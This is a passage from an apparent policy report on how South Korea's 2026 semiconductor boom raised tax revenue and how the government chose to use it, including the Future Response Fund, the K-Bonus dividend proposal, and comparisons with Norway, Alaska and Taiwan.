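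The labour ministry had already begun to retreat from its focus on solidarity wages. It renamed a planned public forum on the subject and widened the agenda to AI's effects on work in general (이, *경영계 “노동시장 유연화” vs 노동계 “초과이윤 재분배”… ‘N% 성과급’ 해법 모색*, 2026). A job-security plan on 9 July promised social dialogue on lost wages, and Financial News' *Discussion on Ways to Offset Wages Cut by AI* (2026) expected this to include how to share the gains from industrial change. The plan also added 600 billion won to a gain-sharing growth fund (뉴스토마토, *AI발 일자리 충격에…성과공유형 성장펀드 '6000억 추가' 조성*, 2026), less than SK Hynix earned in a single day of the third quarter.

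At the forum on 14 July, Kim Young-hoon gave the fullest official version of the shared-contribution argument. 권 reports that he credited companies and their workers, but also tax support, public investment in power and water, subcontractors' workers, and communities that had gone through conflicts over transmission towers. Kim said fair distribution was a surer form of reinvestment. The communities near the towers perhaps have the most straightforward claim, because compensation can be based on the harm to them, regardless of what the chipmakers earn.

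Yoon Dong-yeol, a business professor at Konkuk University, preferred "social solidarity investment" in people, skills and industry to dividing up one year's surplus. The head of the Minimum Wage Commission suggested the same day that part of the excess tax revenue should support low-paid workers and small businesses. Both ideas moved the discussion back towards public spending.

A committee under the prime minister and the two main union federations held another forum on 23 July. The economist Jung Seung-il proposed suspending the chipmakers' tax credits during the boom and spending the money on suppliers' research, training and infrastructure, according to 정 (2026), in *오준호 기본소득정책연구소장, 반도체 초과 이익 "국민에게 일부 직접 환원해야"*. This is one of the summer's more practical ideas because it needs no definition of excess profit beyond a test for when the boom is on, and it suspends a subsidy instead of creating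 a new tax. Its main drawback is making new equipment more expensive during a shortage, though at current margins chipmakers would probably buy most of it anyway.

These discussions produced very little. Kim Young-hoon had promised a green paper, a document setting out questions for public debate, but the ministry does not appear to have published it by early December. Jung (2026) reported in *Labor minister says chip megacluster deregulation plan still not finalized* that by August he was answering questions about looser labour rules for a planned chip cluster in the southwest. According to Financial News, the "single-issue social dialogue" he proposed in September was about that cluster's special-zone bill, including exemptions from the 52-hour working week. 이 reports that the dialogue was still about labour exemptions in November.

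The ministry moved in the opposite direction on profit sharing. Under its guidelines of 3 September, employers do not have to bargain over demands for a fixed percentage of profit. Vice Minister Kwon Chang-jun explained that operating profit also has to cover what shareholders and creditors are entitled to (Lim, 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*). The guidelines do not bind the courts or affect existing bonus agreements, but Kim Young-hoon said that a strike over the May demand at Samsung would be illegal under them (박, 2026, *김영훈 "삼성전자 '영업익 N% 성과급' 요구, 쟁의 땐 불법"*). If shareholders' rights prevent a company's own workers from bargaining for a fixed share, subcontractors' workers will find it even harder to claim one.

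Moon wanted the government to help farmers by expanding the rural community coexistence fund, which was set up in 2017 to compensate them for the trade deal with China. Companies contribute voluntarily, and the fund has collected far less than its target of 100 billion won a year. Neither the government nor the chipmakers appear to have announced an expansion.

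## How chip profits become tax revenue

Samsung and SK Hynix pay corporate tax on their chip profits, so the state takes a share even without a new levy. The top national rate is 25%, but the central government keeps only about 15 won of each extra 100 won of profit, and it receives the money months after the companies earn it. When Kim Yong-beom proposed the people's dividend in May 2026, the chipmakers had not yet paid corporate tax on any of that year's profits.

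### Where 100 won of extra profit goes

South Korea's Corporate Tax Act sets a top rate of 25% on a company's taxable profit above 300 billion won. SK Hynix averaged more than 300 billion won in profit a day in the first quarter of 2026, so the top rate applies to nearly all of its profit. In December 2025, parliament raised this rate from 24% for financial years beginning in 2026. Cities and counties collect a separate local income tax under the Local Tax Act, with a top rate of 2.5%.

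The central government must then share its part. The Local Allocation Tax Act gives local governments 19.24% of internal taxes, which include corporate tax, income tax and value-added tax (VAT) but exclude customs duties and several earmarked taxes. The Local Education Finance Grant Act gives another 20.79% to the regional education offices that run state schools.

| Out of 100 won of extra taxable profit | At the full 25% rate | At the 17% minimum |
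|---|---|---|
| Central government | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Local governments, from national tax | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Education offices, from national tax | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Cities and counties, from local income tax | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Company | 72.5 | 80.5 |

The right-hand column is for a company with very large tax credits for equipment and research. A large company must still pay at least 17% of its taxable profit in tax, and it carries any credits it can't use into later years.

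Credits depend on what a company invests, so higher memory prices raise profit but not credits. SK Hynix is also far above the minimum tax. If it made 265 trillion won in 2026, its tax at 25% would be about 66 trillion won and the minimum about 45 trillion. It would need 21 trillion won of credits to reach the minimum, almost four times the most its 2025 equipment spending could have earned. The left-hand column is therefore the better guide to this boom, though it is still approximate because operating profit differs from taxable profit and the companies earn some of their profit abroad.

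Local governments and education offices together receive 12.5 won, and the central government keeps 15 won. A national dividend would have to come out of the central government's share unless parliament changed the rules for sharing the tax.

### Taxes on bonuses and share trading

The government collects more tax on profit that a chipmaker pays out as bonuses than on profit it keeps. The company deducts bonuses from its taxable profit, so the treasury loses 25 won of corporate tax for every 100 won paid out, but employees pay income tax at rates that rise to 45%. If a worker with taxable income of 80 million won also received a bonus of 510 million won, the average that the Bank of Korea expects in Samsung's chip division, the worker's national income tax would rise by about 198 million won, or 39% of the bonus.

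Taxing all 60 trillion won of the bonuses due in 2027 at that rate would raise roughly 23 trillion won. The government expects income tax revenue to rise from 152.4 trillion won in 2026 to 180 trillion in 2027, and larger chip bonuses could account for around two-thirds of the increase.

Share trading has been a surprisingly large source of extra revenue. Sellers of shares on the main market pay a securities transaction tax of 0.05% and a special tax for rural development of 0.15%, whether they made a profit or a loss. On the smaller KOSDAQ market, they pay only the transaction tax, at 0.20%. Shares worth 991.2 trillion won changed hands in August 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier (양, 2026, *반도체·증시 덕에 세수도 ‘쑥’…9월까지 385조, 작년보다 95.4조↑*). At 0.20%, that trading would yield about 2.0 trillion won, and the two taxes together brought in 2.1 trillion won in September.

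| Trillion won, January–September 2026 | Collected | Increase from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 127.8 | 51.9 |
| Income tax | 110.8 | 15.7 |
| VAT | 67.5 | 7.4 |
| Special tax for rural development | 16.4 | 10.3 |
| Securities transaction tax | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| All national taxes | 385.0 | 95.4 |

The two taxes related to share trading added 17.8 trillion won, more than income tax did. Part of the increase came because the government had raised the transaction tax back to its 2023 rate. Chip shares drove much of the stock market rally, so some of the money comes from the AI boom, but this revenue depends on how often investors trade and could dry up while the chipmakers are still making record profits. In October the two taxes brought in only 0.3 trillion won more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits on strong income*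 (2026).

Parliament created the rural tax in 1994 to help farming and fishing communities cope with cheaper imports. Those communities therefore already have a claim on some of the boom's revenue, much as the lawmaker Moon Geum-joo demanded in April. However, the money comes mainly from people who trade shares.

### Why the money arrived in August

For most of 2026, corporate tax revenue showed little sign of the boom.

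| Corporate tax in 2026, trillion won | Collected | Increase from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–April | 39.0 | 3.2 |
| January–July | 51.8 | 4.4 |
| January–September | 127.8 | 51.9 |

Companies whose financial year ends in December settle their tax the following spring, so the payments of early 2026 were mostly for 2025, before the steepest price rises. The first payment on 2026 profits was the interim prepayment, which covers January to June. According to *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* (이, 2026), companies in large business groups, including Samsung and SK Hynix, draw up provisional half-year accounts, file a return at the end of August and spread the payment over August and September. Many smaller companies can instead pay half of the previous year's tax. If the chipmakers had done that, most of the windfall would have arrived in 2027.

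The rise in corporate tax revenue is consistent with the chipmakers' accounts. Samsung and SK Hynix made a combined operating profit of about 245 trillion won in the first half of 2026, up from about 28 trillion a year before. A quarter of that increase is about 54 trillion won. Corporate tax from all companies in August and September rose by somewhat less, 47.5 trillion, as one would expect given tax credits and profits earned abroad.

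The finance ministry had said that the boom would show up fully in tax revenue from August, according to Asiae's *Securities Transaction Tax Surges 338%* (2026). National tax revenue was already 33 trillion won higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but most of the increase came from other taxes. So in May, Kim was proposing a use for money the government could reasonably expect but did not yet have.

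Tax on the second half of 2026 is due in March and April 2027. If the two companies make as much profit in the fourth quarter as in the third, they will have made about 381 trillion won in those six months and will owe up to 95 trillion won in national tax. Local income tax has no interim prepayment, so cities with chip factories will receive theirs for the whole of 2026 in the spring of 2027.

### How the 2026 estimate rose

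The government collected 373.9 trillion won in national tax in 2025. Estimates for 2026 then rose by 88.4 trillion won in just over a year.

| Date | Basis | Estimate of 2026 national tax, trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Original budget plan | 390.2 |
| March 2026 | Supplementary budget | 415.4 |
| June 2026 | Growth in January–April continues all year | 431.5 |
| 27 September 2026 | Officials' expectations before the announcement | more than 465.4 |
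| 30 September 2026 | Finance ministry's re-estimate | 478.6 |

The original plan assumed that corporate tax would grow by only 3.6%, according to Asiae's *Next Year's Tax Revenue to Reach 390 Trillion Won*. By the end of March the government expected more. It decided to use excess tax revenue to fund the whole of a supplementary budget responding to the economic crisis caused by the war in the Middle East, according to Asiae's *National Tax Revenue Up 3.8 Trillion Won Year-on-Year* (2026). About 25 trillion won of extra revenue was therefore already set aside for that budget before Kim wrote his post.

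Revenue from January to April was 164.1 trillion won, up 15.4% from a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Tax Revenue Likely to Exceed Supplementary Budget Forecast by 16 Trillion Won* (2026). The June figure of 431.5 trillion won is the 2025 total plus 15.4%. 정 (2026), in *반도체 호황에 초과세수...전망치 15조 웃돌아*, also gives a lower figure of 425.1 trillion won, based on the government usually collecting 38.6% of annual revenue by the end of April. Both methods assume a normal year, so they missed the unusually large payments due in August and September.

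The September re-estimate put excess tax revenue at 63.2 trillion won. Corporate tax accounted for 35.0 trillion of that, income tax for 15.6 trillion and VAT for 2.4 trillion, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 올해 63조 초과세수 전망…반도체 호황 영향*. Not all of the excess was a tax on chip profits, since income tax also rose because people sold more property, and VAT because imports and consumer spending grew.

The excess is 88.4 trillion won instead of 63.2 trillion when measured against the original budget. Politicians who propose to share "the excess" usually mean the smaller sum, which leaves out the money the supplementary budget used.

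The new estimate looks accurate. The government had collected 432.1 trillion won by the end of October and needed another 46.5 trillion in the last two months to reach it, 8% more than it collected in the same months of 2025. October revenue was up 14.6% from a year earlier. If that growth continued, revenue for the year would exceed the estimate by about 3 trillion won. A much larger gap is unlikely because by September companies had already paid 93.7% of the corporate tax expected for the year. A finance ministry official told 양 that the corporate tax forecast deserved full marks, though the ministry made it a month after companies had filed their interim returns.

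### Why 63 trillion won became 56 trillion

*반도체붐에 세수 '역대 최대'…미래기금에 56조 더 넣을 수 있어* (이, 2026) reports that about 56 trillion won of the excess can go into the Future Response Fund, which the government plans to use for the windfall. 최 gives a more exact figure of 56.2 trillion won but doesn't explain what happened to the other 7.0 trillion.

The 7.0 trillion won can't be the share of local governments and education offices. At the legal rates, they would be due about 22 trillion of the 56.2 trillion won, leaving roughly 34 trillion for the central government.

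The 56.2 trillion won figure most likely covers only internal taxes, while the 63.2 trillion figure covers all national taxes. The bill that would set up the fund uses internal taxes to calculate the fund's main source of money. The figures for individual taxes also fit this interpretation. Corporate tax, income tax and VAT make up 53.0 trillion won of the excess, so other internal taxes, such as those on share trades and inheritances, would have to supply 3.2 trillion. The remaining 7.0 trillion would come from other national taxes, such as the rural development tax, which the government expects to bring in 20.3 trillion won this year.

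Neither figure is spare cash. On 30 September ministers agreed to direct the extra revenue towards housing, jobs and finance for people on low incomes, and to use part of it to issue fewer government bonds, according to 임's *추경보다 63조 더 걷힌다…주거·일자리·서민금융에 활용* (2026). 이데일리's *반도체 호황에 초과세수 63조* (2026) reports that the government planned to cut bond sales by several trillion won from October. The budget deficit shrank by more than 70 trillion won in a year, but central government debt still grew by more than 100 trillion won between the end of 2025 and September 2026, according to 김's *9월까지 국세수입 385조…법인세만 52조 급증* (2026).

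### The windfall of 2021 and 2022

Kim wrote that the government spent the excess revenue from the previous chip boom without any guiding principle. Rising house and share prices also contributed to that windfall, and forecasters were too pessimistic in the middle of the pandemic.

| Trillion won | Original budget | Revised budget | National tax collected | Difference from original budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
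| 2021 | 282.7 | 314.3 | 344.1 | +61.4 |
| 2022 | 343.4 | 396.6 | 395.9 | +52.5 |
| 2023 | 400.5 | – | 344.1 | −56.4 |
| 2024 | 367.3 | – | 336.5 | −30.8 |
| 2025 | 382.4 | 372.1 | 373.9 | −8.5 |
| 2026 | 390.2 | 415.4 | 478.6 (estimate) | +88.4 |

Most of the money went into two supplementary budgets. The first, in July 2021, used 31.5 trillion won of expected excess revenue. It paid 250,000 won each to nearly nine in ten people and compensated small businesses for pandemic losses. The second, in May 2022, used 53.3 trillion won. It gave small businesses at least 6 million won each and sent about 23 trillion won to local governments and education offices under the sharing rules. Together, the two budgets set aside 9.5 trillion won to reduce debt, about 11% of the excess revenue they used.

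Kim's criticism is only partly fair. Many of these businesses had lost customers because the government restricted their opening hours, and helping them was a reasonable use of the money. But parliament decided how to use each windfall as it came, and neither budget put money aside for a year when revenue fell short.

The government based its 2023 budget on the high revenue of 2022, and then memory prices collapsed. Corporate tax fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 80.4 trillion in 2023 and 62.5 trillion in 2024. In 2024, neither Samsung nor SK Hynix owed any national corporate tax on its 2023 results. Corporate tax accounted for nearly half of the total shortfall in 2023 and 2024, according to 임 (2026), in *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'*.

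In 2023 the government drew on its foreign exchange stabilisation fund and withheld 18.6 trillion won from local governments and education offices, which had received much more than they expected in 2022.

Tax revenue exceeded the original budgets by a total of 114 trillion won in 2021 and 2022, then fell short by a total of 96 trillion over the next three years. If the government had saved the whole excess, it could have covered all three shortfalls. No government would have saved all of it during a pandemic, but the comparison supports Kim's case for a rule. It also counts against paying out most of the present windfall at once.

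### Relying on two taxpayers

The government expects national tax revenue of 584.4 trillion won in 2027. Corporate tax would supply 216.7 trillion won, or 37.1% of the total, up from 18.6% in 2024. Income tax would supply 180 trillion won. According to *'삼전닉스' 잘나가니 법인세도 '껑충'···내년 216조원, 소득세 추월* (김, 2026), corporate tax last exceeded income tax in 2012, by only 0.1 trillion won.

The government expects roughly 125 trillion won in tax from Samsung and SK Hynix, which would be more than half of corporate tax revenue and about a fifth of all national tax revenue. If that sum fell by 64%, the estimated drop in SK Hynix's profit under the Bank of Korea's combined shock, the treasury would lose 80 trillion won. By comparison, the 2023 tax shortfall was 56.4 trillion won across all taxes and all companies.

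The delay in payment gives the government some protection in 2027 if memory prices fall. The tax due in spring 2027 is on profits from the second half of 2026, most of which the companies have already made. That payment could reach 95 trillion won, about three-quarters of what the government expects from the two companies for the whole year. A fall in memory prices early in 2027 would reduce the interim prepayment in August but not the spring payment. The loss of revenue would be much greater in 2028, when both payments could be small. Companies can also deduct losses from later profits, so tax revenue may take longer to recover than the chip industry does.

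Official revenue forecasts have been unreliable. The original budget missed actual revenue by an average of about 50 trillion won a year from 2021 to 2026, if the September estimate for 2026 is right. Even against the supplementary budget, the error for 2026 is 15.2%, which is the fifth largest on record according to 최, behind those of 1950, 1988, 1989 and 2000.

The government's forecast was much closer in 2025, but only after it lowered its revenue budget by 10.3 trillion won during the year. Revenue came in 1.8 trillion won above the revised budget, as Financial News reports in *National Tax Revenue Rose by 1.8 Trillion Won Last Year* (2026). Such revisions make the final error look smaller, but they don't help a ministry that has already planned its spending.

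The finance ministry uses an AI model to estimate companies' operating profits before they publish their accounts. According to 임, finance minister Lee Hyoung-il told parliament in October that the ministry had used the model for the March budget but that it had not predicted the boom. Private analysts missed it too. In February they expected Samsung and SK Hynix to make a combined 339 trillion won in 2026, and by September they expected 638 trillion. A revenue forecast based on the February figure would have been too low even with a perfect model of the tax system.

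Forecasts for 2027 have risen even more. The government originally expected 412 trillion won, and in July budget minister Park Hong-keun raised that to more than 500 trillion, according to Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026). Two months later, the budget plan put it at 584.4 trillion. If that proves right, the treasury will collect about 106 trillion won more than in 2026, and none of it will count as excess tax revenue. If memory prices fall sooner than expected, the government could face a shortfall even while collecting record tax revenue.

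## From the dividend idea to the Future Response Fund and the K-Bonus

President Lee Jae Myung spoke against handing out the chip windfall before the chipmakers had paid any corporate tax on their 2026 profits. His government chose to put most of the money into a new Future Response Fund, which parliament approved on 2 December. Two days before the vote, the leader of Lee's party suggested a cash payment after all.

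### From Lee's promise to a law

At a press conference on 8 June, Lee said South Korea would soon announce a large investment project and make good use of the tax revenue from chips, as Shim and Lee report in *South Korea flags new big investment project as tax revenue swells*. He wanted to invest the money for future generations. He said handing it out or using it to pay down the national debt might be "dumb", according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows to secure 'absolute competitiveness' in advanced technologies* (2026).

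Kang Hoon-sik, the presidential chief of staff, announced the fund on 5 July. Connor (2026) writes in *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* that it was meant to support young people, reduce inequality and finance new industries. Kang also told a newspaper that some of the money would go to electricity and water for chip plants, according to Pandey in *South Korea Eyes Public Fund From AI-Driven Semiconductor Profits Amid Economic Surge*. Lee confirmed the plan on 13 July, the budget ministry published the design on 21 August, and the cabinet approved it with the 2027 budget on 1 September.

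South Korea's National Finance Act already had rules for leftover revenue. When a year's accounts close with a surplus, part goes to local governments and part to debt repayment, and the government can use the rest for a supplementary budget. A People Power Party official argued that the new fund would therefore be a second set of accounts with an unclear purpose, according to Financial News' *162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund May Escape Parliamentary Control* (2026).

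But the old rule applies only to money left at the end of the year. In 2021 and 2022 the government spent most of its excess revenue through supplementary budgets before the rule could take effect. The general budget also works one year at a time, while a fund can keep money for later. Vice finance minister Jo Yong-beom compared the fund to a dam, as Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026) reports.

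The law establishing the fund passed with 158 votes in favour, 95 against and 9 abstentions, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The fund starts operating in 2027.

### How money enters the fund

Most of the fund's money is additional tax revenue, a term the budget ministry introduced in August. The ministry calculates a trend for next year from the average annual growth of internal tax collections over the past ten years. Any budgeted revenue above the trend counts as additional, according to Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026). If the trend is 350 trillion won and budgeted revenue is 500 trillion, the additional revenue is 150 trillion.

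Unlike the excess tax revenue that Kim Yong-beom wanted to use, additional tax revenue does not disappear when officials forecast a boom correctly.

However, a long boom also raises the trend. Suppose collections grow by 5% a year for nine years and by 50% in the tenth. The ten-year average then rises from 5% to about 9%, and revenue has to grow faster than before to exceed the trend. The National Assembly Budget Office expects 167.8 trillion won of above-trend revenue in 2027 and some in 2028, but none in 2029 or 2030 (임, 2026, *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*). This could happen without a slump, because tax revenue could stay high while the trend rises to meet it.

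The government's September plan gave the fund 162.3 trillion won. Most reports describe all of this as additional tax revenue, but 임 puts the additional revenue at 158.5 trillion and attributes the rest to deposits from special accounts and other sources. 이 (2026) reports in *올해 초과세수 50조 웃돌 듯…내년 미래대응기금 200조 넘어설 전망* that in late September the government had not yet decided whether to add all of the excess tax revenue from 2026 to the fund. By December, the government planned to add most of it.

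| Excess internal tax revenue of 2026 | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Total | 56.2 |
| Used to sell fewer government bonds | −5.0 |
| Local governments' share | −10.8 |
| Most that the fund can receive | 40.4 |

The government will still subtract money to cover shortfalls in other accounts. With the 2026 excess and parliament's changes, the fund comes to 201.5 trillion won.

This calculation excludes education offices, which would have received 11.7 trillion won under their old 20.79% share. The August plan ended that share, which dated from 1972. Under the new formula, their grant depends on economic growth and, to a lesser extent, the number of school-age children, and the total cannot fall from one year to the next. Local governments keep their 19.24% share, but it no longer applies to money that goes into the fund.

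Under the old formulas, local governments and education offices would have received about 63 trillion won of the 158.5 trillion. The central government therefore gains control of much more of the boom revenue. Local areas and schools will get some of it back through the fund's regional and education accounts, but ministers and parliament will decide what it is spent on.

### What the fund pays for in 2027

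Parliament approved 38.97 trillion won of spending in four accounts. The amounts below come from 임, and the examples come from Money Today and Financial News reports on the government's August and September plans.

| Account | Trillion won | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Growth engines | 13.7 | Advanced AI models, new shares in the state-controlled power company KEPCO, water for a chip complex in the southwest |
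| Regions | 9.8 | Grants for regional growth, community centres, a wider basic income for farming and fishing villages |
| Education and talent | 9.0 | Full scholarships at regional national universities, student internships |
| Youth | 6.4 | Support for people starting their first job |

The government had asked for 45.4 trillion won. Parliament moved 11 programmes to the general budget and other funds, including a basic allowance for children, grants for births and marriages, and rental housing for young adults. It also added five programmes, one of which provides 1 trillion won to repair old school buildings, according to 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*.

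Moving the child and marriage payments makes the fund look more like an investment fund, but the payments cost the same. Parents will expect the allowance every year, and the ordinary budget will have to cover it after the boom ends. Parliament also used the fund's savings to pay for a net 4.1 trillion won in additions to the 2027 budget. Some of these costs, such as childcare for children under three, will also recur every year.

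Another 129.2 trillion won goes into reserve for later investment and for years when tax revenue falls short. Most of the remaining roughly 33 trillion won appears to support the rest of the budget, for instance by replacing bonds the government would otherwise have sold.

### How close the fund comes to Kim Yong-beom's proposal

Kim wanted the country to agree in advance on a principle for the money. The trend formula does this for money entering the fund by limiting how much boom revenue ministers can treat as ordinary income. The rules for spending are much looser. Parliament approves a plan each year, and the government can then change the amount for each major item by up to 20% without further approval.

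The bill originally set that limit at 30%, the usual level for funds that the law classes as financial. Other funds have a limit of 20%. Lowering the bill's limit was one of the opposition's few gains, but the government can still move large sums because many of the items are worth trillions of won.

The reserve is more of a concern because in September ministers wanted to be able to use it without a supplementary budget whenever "policy needs arise" (Financial News' translation), which could cover almost anything. Critics called the fund a slush fund, according to Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026). Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party chairman, told parliament on 7 September that he would be the first to oppose it if the government treated it as pocket money. He was also open to adjusting its goals if the parties discussed them and the public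 agreed, 뉴스토마토 reports. Song Eon-seok of the People Power Party replied that Kim should start by helping to remove the cash programmes.

The fund is further from Kim Yong-beom's other aim of giving all citizens a return. Its planned spending for 2027 equals about 750,000 won for each of the country's roughly 52 million people, but a retired person in Seoul may get nothing directly. Several items, such as rural basic income and help for young people, resemble the uses he listed in May, and the reserve is somewhat like the state investment fund he mentioned. The four accounts make no special provision for artists or larger pensions.

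### The K-Bonus

On 30 November Kim Min-seok wrote on X that it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a national dividend or K-Bonus when real incomes fall and demand at home is weak. Unlike Kim Yong-beom's argument, this one treats the payment mainly as help in a bad year for households, so the case for it would weaken if incomes recovered, even if chip profits kept rising. After critics attacked the idea, Kim Min-seok added on 3 December, according to the news site Insight, that the public had contributed to the boom, a return to the May argument.

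Analysts calculated the most often mentioned amount, 150,000 won per person, by dividing 7.8 trillion won, or 20% of the fund's planned spending, by the population. The table compares this amount with other sums the government could in theory pay out.

| Source of the money | Trillion won | Won per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the fund's planned 2027 spending | 7.8 | 150,000 |
| The most the fund can receive from 2026 excess revenue | 40.4 | 780,000 |
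| The fund's whole reserve | 129.2 | 2.5 million |

These sums overlap, since most of the 2026 excess goes into the reserve.

Kwon Chil-seung, the Democratic Party's policy chief, encouraged the 20% calculation by saying on 3 December that the government had discretion over about a fifth of the fund. Rhie Sang-min, a senior research fellow at the Fiscal Reform Institute, told Kim Bo-kyoung that this misreads the rule. The government may raise or cut spending on items already in the plan by up to 20%. It could put more into scholarships, for example, but it can't take a fifth from every programme to start a new one. The 2027 plan contains no national dividend, so parliament would have to pass a supplementary budget.

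Rhie said the same of the reserve, which the government could move into the general budget but would still need parliament's approval to spend on a new payment. The 150,000 won figure is therefore arbitrary, because once parliament has to vote on a supplementary budget anyway, the 20% limit no longer determines how large the payment can be.

Adding a payment to the 2027 budget was practically impossible by the time Kim Min-seok made his suggestion. According to 이 (2026), in *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나*, the government could in theory use a supplementary budget early in 2027, paid for from the reserve. The Democratic Party has enough votes to pass one, but the National Finance Act allows supplementary budgets only for reasons such as disaster, recession, mass unemployment or another major change in conditions. With the Bank of Korea forecasting growth of 4.1%, the government would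 find it hard to cite a recession.

The opposition also objects that cash payments would raise prices. Park Choong-kwon, a People Power Party spokesman, pointed to November's rise in the benchmark interest rate to 3.25% and said the ruling party was talking about putting money into the economy while the central bank was tightening. He called the K-Bonus "a bill sent to future generations", Kim Bo-kyoung reports.

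The objection is weak against a payment of 7.8 trillion won, which is about 0.25% of GDP. Such a payment would add less than 0.1 percentage points to consumption growth, based on the Bank of Korea's estimate for the additional payments already planned for 2027. The effect would probably be even smaller because much of the money would go to people who don't need it soon. A payment of 40 trillion won would be much riskier.

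Concerns about inflation apply to the rest of the budget as well as the K-Bonus. Total spending in 2027 will be 825 trillion won, 13.3% more than in the original 2026 budget. That increase is about twelve times as large as a 7.8 trillion won bonus. The Korea Times editorial *$562 bil. gamble on chip boom* (2026) warned of inflation when the government presented its spending plan, three months before anyone mentioned a K-Bonus.

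On 9 December budget minister Park Hong-keun said the government had never reviewed the idea, according to Edaily. His ministry would have to draft the supplementary budget, so for now the K-Bonus is only a party leader's suggestion.

### Cash, a permanent fund, debt or industry

Cash is quick and reaches everyone, and equal payments help poor households most in proportion to their income. Even one person's payment of 150,000 won is about 12% of the average monthly household income in the poorest fifth, and about 1% in the richest fifth. People can also decide for themselves what they need.

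The main drawback of the K-Bonus is that it is temporary. A payment in 2027 could cause household income to fall in 2028, as the end of the consumption coupons did in 2026, and could create pressure for another payment. If the aim is to help people whose incomes are falling, the government could give them several times as much by paying only them.

A permanent fund would avoid the sudden end by saving the money and paying out only the returns. Oh Jun-ho's proposal in June would have put 100 trillion won a year into a national fund. The payment that a fund can sustain is its value multiplied by its return after inflation, divided by the population:

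100 trillion won × 3% ÷ 52 million people ≈ 58,000 won per person a year

That is less than 5,000 won a month. To pay 150,000 won every year, the fund would need about 260 trillion won, more than the entire Future Response Fund.

The strongest argument for such a fund is that today's children and people not yet born would share in the boom. Its weakness is that the payments would be small. Ten years of deposits on the scale Oh proposed would support annual payments of about 580,000 won per person, but the National Assembly Budget Office expects above-trend revenue for only two years.

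Repaying debt is less visible but safer. The government's September plan included net bond sales of 96.3 trillion won in 2027, according to Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), and parliament then cut new borrowing by another 5 trillion. In 2027, the government will therefore borrow roughly 91 trillion won more than it repays while putting 129 trillion into reserve. Fiscal scholars have called the fund a reservoir built on debt, as 여 (2026) reports in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*.

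Hwang Sung-hyun, an economist at Incheon National University, told 박 that this is the fund's basic flaw. Kim Woo-cheol of the University of Seoul objected to the new clause that lets the government repay bonds from the reserve. He argued that saving a surplus and later using it to pay off debt makes sense, but that a government that borrows to build the fund would be repaying debt with borrowed money.

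If the government pays interest of 3% above inflation, avoiding 100 trillion won of debt saves it 3 trillion won a year, the same amount the permanent fund in the example earns. A fund does better only if its returns exceed the interest on the debt, which usually means taking more risk. Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University described the plan as borrowing to invest in shares.

The presidential office defends the fund as a way to save systematically for several kinds of investment instead of simply repaying bonds, according to the news agency Newspim. A reserve might also have prevented what happened in 2023, when the government responded to a shortfall partly by withholding money from local governments and education offices. And South Korea's debt is not especially high for a rich country. The final budget puts it at 1,509.5 trillion won in 2027, or 48.0% of GDP. But a reserve as large as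 the year's net borrowing is hard to justify as a precaution, unless ministers expect a very bad slump or have other plans for the money.

Lee prefers to invest the money in industry, which could raise output for decades. The case is strongest for power lines and water supplies, because chip factories can't run without them and private companies struggle to build them alone. Kim and colleagues report that the September plan set aside 21.3 trillion won in the 2027 budget for such chip infrastructure. That is considerably more than the fund's entire growth account.

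The case for taxpayers financing much else in the industry is weaker. Samsung and SK Hynix have more cash than they can quickly spend, and a separate public-private fund for high-tech industries already exists (Financial Services Commission, *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion*, 2025). Investing chip tax revenue in the chip industry also makes the country more dependent on it. If memory prices collapse, the government could lose tax revenue and investment returns in the same year. Spending on scholarships or other industries carries less of that risk.

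### Norway, Alaska and Taiwan

Kim Yong-beom cited Norway as his example in May, but Norway sends no payments to individuals. Alaska and Taiwan are therefore closer to what most people mean by a dividend.

| | Source of the money | Rule | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | The state's income from oil and gas | Over time, spend no more than the expected real return, now put at 3% a year | Goes into the government budget |
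| Alaska | At least a quarter of royalties and similar income from oil and minerals | Withdraw up to about 5% of the fund's average value a year; legislators set the dividend | $1,000 per eligible resident in 2025 |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Tax revenue above the 2024 budget | A special law for one payment | NT$10,000 per person, about $320 |
| South Korea, Future Response Fund | Tax revenue above a ten-year trend, and most of the 2026 excess | Parliament approves a spending plan each year | Programmes in four areas |

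Norway and Alaska can sell their oil only once, so saving the proceeds turns one public asset into another. South Korea's windfall is tax revenue from private companies' profits, which could continue for decades or mostly disappear in the next slump. This uncertainty makes it harder to judge how much of the revenue to treat as temporary, but there is still reason to save some of it.

Norway also avoided the problem South Korean economists complain about. Its parliament created the fund in 1990, but the government made its first deposit only in 1996, after the budget had moved into surplus. The fund invests entirely abroad, so its value doesn't depend on the Norwegian economy. By contrast, the South Korean government is still borrowing, and much of the Future Response Fund's planned spending supports South Korean industry.

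Alaska's experience shows the risks of regular payments. A formula based on the fund's earnings set the dividend from 1982 until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend because low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit. Legislators have since argued almost every year about how to divide the money between dividends and public services. Even a $1,000 payment requires a very large fund. Alaska's holds more than $100,000 for each resident, while South Korea's will hold about $2,900.

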